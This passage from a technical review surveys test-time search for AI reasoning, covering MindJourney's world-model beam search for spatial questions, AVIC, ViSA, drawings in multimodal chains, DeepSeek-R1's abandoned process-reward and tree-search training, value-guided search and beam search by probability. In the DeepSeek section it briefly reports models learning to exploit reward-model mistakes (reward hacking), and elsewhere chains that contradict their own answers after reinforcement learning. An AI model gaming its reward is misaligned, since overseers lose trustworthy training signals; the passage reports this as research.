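| Round | Movements | Position of the bin in the view | Exploration | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left 9° | Left of centre | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | Left 18° | Near the centre | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | Left 27° | Just right of centre | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | Forward 0.75 m | Cut off at the left edge | 3 | 2 |
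| 2 | Left 18°, forward 0.75 m | Near the centre | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Left 27°, forward 0.75 m | Clearly right of centre | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | Left 27°, left 27° | Out of view | 2 | 2 |

After the first round, the search keeps the left turns of 18° and 27° and saves the view from the 27° turn. Neither chain can now turn right, so each has six continuations, and the second round renders 12 views. The search saves the view after a 27° turn and a move of 0.75 metres forward. The vision-language model then receives the photograph, the two saved views and a description of the movements that led to each. It answers that the bin would be on the right.

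An ordinary beam search takes its answer from a chain that was never pruned. MindJourney can use a saved view even after dropping the branch that produced it, so a pruning mistake loses only the views further along that branch.

### Gains on the SAT questions

Yang and colleagues ran up to three rounds of search per question on the Spatial Aptitude Training (SAT) benchmark, using 150 multiple-choice questions about real photographs and 500 about computer-generated rooms. They tested two world models, their own and the publicly available Stable Virtual Camera. When they tested OpenAI's o1, they saved money by using GPT-4o for the search and o1 only for the final answer.

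| Questions and model | Alone | With their own world model | With Stable Virtual Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, GPT-4o | 60.3% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Real, GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 82.6% | not tested |
| Real, InternVL3-14B | 59.3% | 65.3% | not tested |
| Real, o1 | 74.6% | 84.7% | 77.3% |
| Generated, GPT-4o | 61.0% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Generated, GPT-4.1 | 66.4% | 75.4% | not tested |
| Generated, InternVL3-14B | 61.6% | 71.6% | not tested |
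| Generated, o1 | 72.4% | 76.8% | 78.6% |

The effect depended on the type of question. On real photographs, with the first world model, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 75.7% on questions about the consequences of a movement, but fell from 85.0% to 69.6% on questions about whether an object had moved between two photographs. MindJourney simulates a camera moving through a static scene, which gives no direct evidence about a moving object.

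The size of the gain is uncertain because other researchers measured different baselines on the same real-photograph questions. In *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 scored 74.0% alone and 77.3% with MindJourney and Stable Virtual Camera, a gain of five questions out of 150. Kancheti and colleagues report 68.7% for GPT-4o with an ordinary chain of thought and no world model, about the same as GPT-4o with MindJourney. Yang and colleagues prompted the baseline model to give only the answer but allowed brief reasoning when they supplied imagined views, so some of the improvement may come from the difference in prompts.

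### Depth, thresholds and faulty views

Yang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the score threshold, using GPT-4o and their own world model. Accuracy on real photographs peaked at two rounds and fell slightly at three, while accuracy on generated rooms rose through the third round. The world model had trained mostly on simulated indoor scenes, so it rendered generated rooms more reliably when the camera moved far from its starting point.

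A low threshold let in poor views, and a very high one excluded useful views. The beam width was two throughout, so the experiments don't show whether keeping more movement sequences would help. Removing the descriptions of the movements lowered GPT-4.1's score on real photographs from 82.6% to 73.0%.

The rendered views contained several kinds of error. Some forward movements covered the wrong distance, probably because the training videos used inconsistent scales. Some turns also moved the camera sideways or tilted the scene. In one set of images, a dog lost its body. Yu and colleagues show a case in which a table that mattered to the question disappeared from the imagined views.

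Such errors are hard for an evaluator to detect because it has no photograph from the new position for comparison. The evaluator can also reject a good view. In one of MindJourney's failures, a 9° left turn brought the relevant rubbish bin into view, but the vision-language model scored the image too low for it to be kept.

### Is it the search or the extra views?

*Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling* (Jha, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the scoring contributes by replacing the helpfulness scores with random ones. The test used InternVL3-14B, Stable Virtual Camera and the 150 questions based on real photographs. The table also includes ViSA, the paper's own scoring method.

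| Rounds | Views kept | Random scores | MindJourney's scores | ViSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 66.0% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 64.0% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 63.3% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 58.7% | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 59.3% | 63.3% | 68.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 67.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

With one round, using MindJourney's scores improved results by an average of only 0.8 points over using random scores, or about one question. With two rounds, the improvement was 5.2 points. But even the random version used MindJourney's exploration scores to decide which movements to extend in the second round. The experiment therefore tests how to choose views for the final answer, but doesn't show whether guided movement is better than random movement.

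The model scored only 41.3% without imagined views, below the 50% expected from random guessing on two-choice questions. Something probably went wrong in that baseline, so the gain of over 20 points from random views is likely overstated. The comparisons between scoring methods don't depend on the baseline.

ViSA has the model write two to four short claims about what changed in each view, such as "the chair moved closer to the right edge". A second call checks each claim against the images. The view's score is the share of claims that the images support, multiplied by the average confidence. If three of four claims pass with an average confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.6. ViSA worked best with one round and four views, and a second round did not improve results overall.

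On MMSI-Bench, a harder set of four-choice questions, no scoring method gave consistent gains as the number of views or rounds increased, and accuracy stayed between 26% and 36%. Many of these questions depend on fine details that the world model tends to blur, so selecting views better can help only a little.

Yu and colleagues fixed the number of imagined views in advance. GPT-4.1 scored 74% with none, 76% with one and 80% with two. Adding more views did not improve accuracy further and eventually lowered it. In a separate diagnosis, accuracy was 62.0% without imagined views, 66.6% with them, and 75.3% when the researchers counted a question as solved if either approach got it right. By these figures, imagined views corrected about 20 of 150 answers and made about 13 correct answers wrong.

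AVIC first decides whether it needs an imagined view. If so, the model writes several complete plans of up to six movements each, the world model renders them, and an evaluator picks one. This is best-of-N over movement plans, and it did at least as well as MindJourney's beam search.

| Method with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Seconds per question | World-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagined views | 74.0% | 4 | 0 |
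| MindJourney | 77.3% | 178 | 12.4 |
| AVIC | 79.3% | 29 | 0.7 |

AVIC and MindJourney differ by only three questions in accuracy but by a large margin in time. AVIC also depends on rendering quality. With o1, it scored 85.3% using Stable Virtual Camera and 77.3% using Cosmos, a world model with less stable camera movement. On a navigation task in real buildings, adding AVIC to a GPT-4o agent raised the success rate only from 36.0% to 37.5%.

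Yu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide when to imagine and which movements to try. In training, it gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.1 for each movement and 0.5 for a wrong answer without imagined views. With GPT-4o giving the final answers, accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 69.3% when GPT-4o also made those decisions. The trained model imagined views for 92% of the questions but used only 3.6 views on average, so it limited imagination mostly by using few views rather than by skipping it. Without the 0.5-point penalty, it skipped imagination too often and accuracy fell to 62.7%.

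### Using the world model without rendering images

Rendering an image and reading it back can lose geometric information that the world model had computed. Wang and colleagues therefore pass selected internal states of the world model directly to the vision-language model. Their system follows one sequence of movements instead of a beam. After each movement, it adds the new internal states to the context and decides whether to move again.

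Training rewards each movement by

r = a × s × (V after − V before)

V is the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer. The factor a measures whether the movement matches the model's stated intention, and s measures whether the predicted scene is reliable. A movement that raises V from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.3 if both factors are 1, and 0 if the scene is unreliable. This discourages the model from relying on views far outside what the original images show.

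Across three benchmarks, the system outperformed its base model by 16.0% on average and the best system with rendered images by 8.3%. In a preliminary test, ordinary images worked better than the internal states when there were few training examples, but the internal states overtook them as the number grew.

### Chains that contain drawings

A model can also add images to its reasoning without a world model. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought*, let GPT-4o-mini write code that edits the given image, for example by drawing an extra line on a geometry diagram. The result became part of the chain. They compared these multimodal chains with text-only ones on ten sets of problems in graphs, geometry, mathematics and image questions. These are the average accuracies:

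| Method | Text only | With drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Majority vote over 5 chains | 59.3% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-5 | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.5% | 78.8% |

For single chains, the whole advantage of drawings came from three sets of graph problems. On the other seven sets, text-only chains averaged 62.7% and chains with drawings 62.1%. With MCTS, drawings led on those seven sets too, averaging 71.6% compared with 66.6% for text alone.

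One reason may be that the image-editing code often fails. In 100 wrong answers from each method, Lin and colleagues found that independently sampled chains often continued after such a failure. The tree searches could drop the failed step, and more of their errors came from the evaluator choosing a wrong chain.

The methods used very different amounts of compute. Beam search kept four chains and tried four next steps for each, and MCTS ran up to 30 simulations. The evaluator judged each candidate five times. A full round of beam search therefore took 80 judgements, while best-of-5 took 25 for the whole problem. On one of the graph tasks, best-of-N kept improving with more samples, so a larger N might have narrowed the gap.

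The study measured how the token limit per chain affects accuracy with drawings, using majority voting on that graph task. Under a tight limit, drawings did worse than text alone because images use up the limit quickly. With a looser limit, accuracy with drawings rose rapidly. These results show that drawings need more tokens, but not whether tree search uses those tokens better than voting does.

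With MCTS and drawings, raising the number of judgements per step from three to seven also increased accuracy on a set of geometry problems from 41.7% to 58.3%. Wan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*, explain that evaluation is harder here than in text because the evaluator has to check both whether a step follows logically and whether it describes the image and its spatial relations correctly.

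### Search during training only

As in mathematics, search can also produce training data for a model that then answers in a single chain. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an MCTS in which several vision-language models propose each next step. Other models, given the image and an estimated depth map, score the step's description of the image, its spatial relations and its logic as +1, 0 or −1 each. The search adds up each scoring model's scores, averages the totals across those models and drops any step with a negative average. A step with totals of 2 and −1 stays because its average is 0.5.

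The researchers then paired better reasoning chains with worse ones and trained their model to prefer the better ones. On SpatialRGPT-Bench, a set of questions about directions, sizes and distances, the model beat its strongest competitor by 9.8% on average. Part of this gain came from a new training method that treats description and reasoning separately. The method improved on standard preference training by 4.1% on questions about spatial relations and 9.0% on questions about quantities.

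Kancheti and colleagues used MCTS with a 72-billion-parameter model to generate roughly 45,000 reasoning chains, including some that backtrack from mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these chains and then used reinforcement learning. After training on the chains, the model averaged 57.7% on spatial questions, below the 64.2% it had scored when answering directly before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 65.1%, but the share of chains that contradicted their own final answer grew from 7.4% to 26.1%.

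Faithful GRPO also requires, during reinforcement learning, that the chain support the answer and that its statements match the image. This reduced contradictions to 1.7% and raised average accuracy to 67.2%. The chains produced by search may have given reinforcement learning a better starting point, but the experiments don't include a model trained without them.

World models can also supply training data. *World2VLM* (2026) compares a MindJourney-style beam search, with a beam width of two and up to three movements, to training the same Qwen2.5-VL model on guidance from a world model. Training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation because the trained model doesn't need to render views for each question.

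## Reasoning models that search within a single chain

Training can also teach a language model to do some of the searching itself as it reasons in text. DeepSeek-R1, from the company DeepSeek, tries ideas, checks them and returns to earlier ones within one chain of thought. DeepSeek also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing it, but dropped both. Later experiments show that an outside search can still help such models if its evaluator suits long chains. In the main test, the outside search beat a majority vote by about six points with two smaller models but by only 1.4 points with the largest.

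### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not training with a PRM. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the PRM to correct them takes more compute and complicates training.

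For the tree search, the researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then ran MCTS guided by a value model. They trained both models on the answers it found and repeated the process, much as AlphaZero learns from its own games. Scaling this up caused two problems. A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so they capped the number of continuations at each node, which could leave the search stuck with a mediocre solution. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guides every step, its errors affected everything the search produced.

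Some of these difficulties are engineering problems. If a chain has no natural steps, a search can cut it into fixed-length blocks, and rollouts can replace human labels. The size of the search space is also partly an engineering problem, since a search can treat a sentence or block as one move, but it still depends on the model to propose good moves.

Reward hacking is a more fundamental problem, because any learned evaluator makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit them over thousands of updates, while a search at test time exploits them on only one question. Unfinished chains are also inherently difficult to judge when the model can correct itself, because it may fix a wrong step later.

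None of this rules out training with search. rStar-Math, which appeared in the same month as DeepSeek-R1, used MCTS to improve both its step-writing model and its evaluator over four rounds, though only on mathematics problems with known answers. DeepSeek's researchers give no scores for their own attempts and caution that their failures don't show the methods cannot work. They also found that PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and could assist a guided search, and that MCTS could help at test time with an already trained value model.

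*DeepSearch* (2025) has since returned to using MCTS in reinforcement learning, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It compares unfinished chains across the whole tree instead of starting again from the question each time. When it selects a wrong chain to learn from, it takes the one in which the model was most confident. This raised average accuracy by 0.86 points over selecting a wrong chain at random.

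### Trying, rejecting and resuming an idea

DeepSeek's final method needs no evaluator for individual steps. For each training question, the model writes 16 complete chains. On mathematics and programming problems, a program checks the final answers, and each chain gets an advantage

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r is its own reward. If four of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right chains get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right chains more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The advantage applies to the whole chain, so a chain that makes a mistake and recovers from it gets credit for the recovery along with everything else.

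The researchers trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in this way without worked examples. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains grew much longer. In one chain, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

A single chain could handle the train question from the start of this report in a similar way:

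```
09:40 to 13:15 is 4 h 35 min.
Subtract the stop: 4 h 10 min.
Check: 09:40 plus 4 h 35 min is 14:15, not 13:15.
Go back: 09:40 to 13:15 is 3 h 35 min.
Subtract the stop: 3 h 10 min.
```

The first two lines follow branch B of the earlier beam search, and the last two follow branch A. Within the single chain, the model can return to the question because the question is still in its context, and it can reuse the idea of subtracting the stop.

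Unlike MCTS, search within a single chain keeps no table of values and visit counts. Whether the model goes back to an earlier step, and how far, depends on what it learned in training. Rejected lines of reasoning also stay in the context, where they take up space and can mislead the model later. A search program would leave them out of the next prompt.

DeepSeek-R1 generates more thinking tokens on harder problems. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o chains used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1 but hardly improved GPT-4o's result.

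According to DeepSeek's researchers, the difference arises because independent chains can't build on one another. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. In the controlled experiments on CountDown and Sudoku, learned backtracking helped on only one of the two.

Long chains can still get stuck on a wrong idea, so DeepSeek-R1 also benefits from several attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a majority vote raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7% (26 problems). At least one of 64 chains was right on 27 problems, so a perfect evaluator choosing among them would have solved only one more problem than the vote. To improve much further on this test, a search would have to produce solutions that independent sampling misses.

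### Recovering search trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another to find out how the models search in their reasoning. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. People have written much less about this game than about chess, so models are less likely to rely on memorised positions.

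The researchers analysed 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. Many commercial models return only a summary. GPT-5 read each chain and listed every move that it explicitly considered, arranged as a tree. In this example, each pair of numbers is a row and a column:

```
Current board
├─ I play (2,4)
│  ├─ opponent replies (1,3)
│  └─ opponent replies (2,2)
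└─ I play (0,3)
```

To check the method, a person built trees by hand for 140 chains. GPT-5's tree matched the hand-built one exactly in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by about one move. The average similarity was 0.956, where 1 means identical. GPT-5 missed more moves at greater depth, but it also wrongly added others there, so the total number of deep moves was about right.

Models that wrote larger trees tended to win more games, including within the same model family. The clearest comparison ran GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, it wrote more tokens, searched larger trees and won more often. Since nothing else about the model changed, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement, but the experiment doesn't show that the larger tree was responsible, because a longer chain also leaves more room to read the board correctly and check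 for threats.

The trees were shallow, with each model's average maximum depth between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research put the figure for people at four to six, but it inferred their trees from the moves they played, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, and depth didn't improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for that number. This is only weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were so few models and depth and breadth rose together.

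### Do models use their deeper analysis?

Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of the tree best predicted the move a model played. They scored each board with a formula that counts features such as two or three pieces in an open line. A short-sighted rule scores the board immediately after each candidate move. A full-tree rule instead assumes that each player chooses the best continuation among those in the tree, and passes the resulting score back up. A third rule mixes the two. When the tree goes only as far as the opponent's reply, it gives a candidate the value

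V = (1 − γ) × (score after the move) + γ × (score after the opponent's best reply)

In an invented example, the opponent's best reply lowers move A's score from 5 to 1 and move B's from 3 to 2.

| Candidate | Short-sighted (γ = 0) | Halfway (γ = 0.5) | Full tree (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

The mixed rule prefers A until γ exceeds 2/3.

The short-sighted rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the short-sighted rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, γ was still zero for ten models but 0.21 to 0.44 for the other three, so those three may have made some use of deeper analysis.

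The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage. If a chain follows one candidate to the opponent's reply and drops another after the first move, the rule compares boards at different stages of play.

In a second test, the researchers removed paragraphs from the reasoning chains of three models and had each model choose again without further reasoning.

| Text removed | Share of moves that changed |
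|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and the longest analysis of another move | 0.0–1.2% |
| As in the second row, but keeping paragraphs that consider only the model's own next move | 2.5–4.5% |

The written analysis therefore affects the choice, but nearly all of the effect comes from paragraphs about the immediate move. Restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies lowered the rates by at most another 2.1 points.

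This is good evidence that a model doesn't need the deeper analysis in its context when it makes the final choice, but weaker evidence that looking ahead was useless. A paragraph that mentions only one move and calls it strong can still reflect a conclusion the model reached by considering the replies.

Chen and colleagues point out that short-sighted play can also be sensible, since a model that often gets the board wrong several moves ahead may do better to ignore the positions it predicted there. The study covers a single game, and the results may not carry over to mathematics, where a chain usually needs its later steps to reach an answer.

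### Searching over blocks of a long chain

An outside search explicitly passes scores back up the tree, or at least drops chains that look unpromising, so it could do something that these models do poorly. But it is hard to find an evaluator for chains of 10,000 tokens or more that contain wrong turns and corrections.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model that doesn't need chains to be divided into steps. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 chains from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They cut each chain at four random points, had the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model finish it from each point, and labelled the result as correct, incorrect or incomplete. The value model learned to predict this label from every position in the new text.

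The procedure needs four completions per chain, however long the chain is. *Math-Shepherd* uses eight per step, which would mean 1,600 for a chain of 200 lines.

The method is a beam search that treats a block of 4,096 tokens as one step and tries two continuations of each surviving chain. With larger budgets, several such searches run separately, as in diverse verifier tree search. The final answer comes from a vote weighted by the values of the finished chains.

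Chains found by the search averaged 11,219 tokens. A typical chain therefore contains only about three blocks, so evaluation takes less than 1% of the computation used to generate text. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy, as shorter openings did for Liao and colleagues.

The researchers tested the method on 120 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions of 2024 and 2025, using the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

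| Reasoning model | Budget in chains | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Only part of the gain came from searching. With the smallest model, using the value model just to weight a vote over 256 complete chains gave 43.2%, and the search added 2.5 points, or about three problems. Wang and colleagues also ran the same search and final vote with blocks chosen at random. Accuracy was lower across the budgets they tried, so the value model helped to choose between unfinished chains.

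Part of the benefit may come from avoiding chains that never finish. The smallest model failed to finish up to half of its chains within the length limit, and the value model had learned to predict this outcome. The search also made chains about 12% shorter on average.

Search guided by either of two older PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters, was only 0.4 points more accurate than a vote weighted by the same PRM. Both had been trained on much shorter solutions, and PRMs had already been unreliable on unfamiliar text in the experiments with ordinary models.

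It is unclear why the 14-billion-parameter model gained so little. The value model was trained on completions by the smallest model, so it may have misjudged what a stronger one could achieve from the same position. The budget was also smaller, and a stronger model may have less to gain. The results also varied by competition, with search 7.4 points less accurate than the vote on the 2025 AIME but more accurate on the other three.

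### Beam search by probability

A wider beam can make results worse. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares several ways of using extra compute on eight open models. Its beam search has no separate evaluator and keeps the partial chains with the highest probability under the model's own distribution.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B became much less accurate once the beam contained more than two chains. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed level or declined. The next table compares a beam of eight chains with a majority vote over eight. It gives combined results for the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions.

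| Model | AIME, beam search | AIME, vote | GPQA, beam search | GPQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 41 | 49 | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 51 | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 49 | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 35 | 42 | 59.6% | 64.6% |

Voting solved more AIME problems than beam search with every model, and the two methods used a similar number of tokens in most cases. QwQ-32B, for example, used 107,000 tokens per question with beam search and 106,000 with voting.

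When chains run to thousands of tokens, many wrong chains may be more probable than the right one, and the guarantees of He and colleagues do not hold in that case. The most probable chains are also often nearly identical, so a wider beam may add little variety.

These results show that keeping several partial chains is not enough without a good way to rank them. They are consistent with the results for value-guided search, which ranks long blocks with a trained evaluator and ends with a vote. Agarwal and colleagues conclude more broadly that beam search is a poor choice for complex reasoning, but they tested only ranking by probability.

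### Two comparisons that seem to conflict

Studies also seem to disagree about whether longer chains work better than more chains. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that parallel samples gave more coverage than longer chains for the same number of tokens. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found that longer chains were almost always more accurate than majority voting for the same number of tokens.

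One difference is the measure. Varied attempts can raise coverage even when the right answer comes up too rarely to win a majority vote.

The studies also used different methods to lengthen chains. Zeng and colleagues removed the model's final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively" and let it continue, up to 40 times. When the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started from a wrong answer, it kept that answer in 72% of revisions. QwQ changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Continuing a chain this way is therefore inefficient for finding new answers, and ten fresh attempts cover more possibilities.

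Aggarwal and Welleck instead used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for a requested number of tokens. In the basic version, the reward is

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct chain that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.7, and a wrong chain of exactly the requested length earns 0. The model can therefore learn to plan its solution to fit the requested length, whereas a model that receives an unexpected "Wait" has already finished its solution.

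L1's chains were also shorter, at about 3,600 tokens. The chains in the other study were often much longer, and accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers limited them to fewer than 16,000 tokens. Lengthening chains can therefore help more than adding chains until the model has enough room to work out a solution, after which adding chains can help more. With the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, extra revisions improved accuracy up to about 10,000 tokens and then stopped helping.

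How much a model benefits from a longer chain also seems to depend on its training. When Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long chains on hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its short chains and 48% of its long ones. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%. They suspect that the models' different reinforcement learning algorithms explain the difference, but didn't train models to test this.

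Zeng and colleagues use length to improve the vote itself. If c chains give the same answer and their average length is l tokens, that answer scores

c / log l

Because of the logarithm, length does little more than break ties. Five chains averaging 8,000 tokens score 0.56 and five averaging 20,000 score 0.50, but six averaging 20,000 score 0.61. With 16 chains on 90 AIME problems, the method beat an ordinary vote by 0.9 to 2.2 points for three of five models and was slightly worse for the other two.

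Neither comparison includes a search that prunes partial chains. Commercial products with a "parallel thinking" mode may not use one either, because that name could describe independent chains followed by a vote, a model that reads several finished answers and writes a new one, or a tree search. Readers need a description of the method to tell whether a product selects among unfinished chains.
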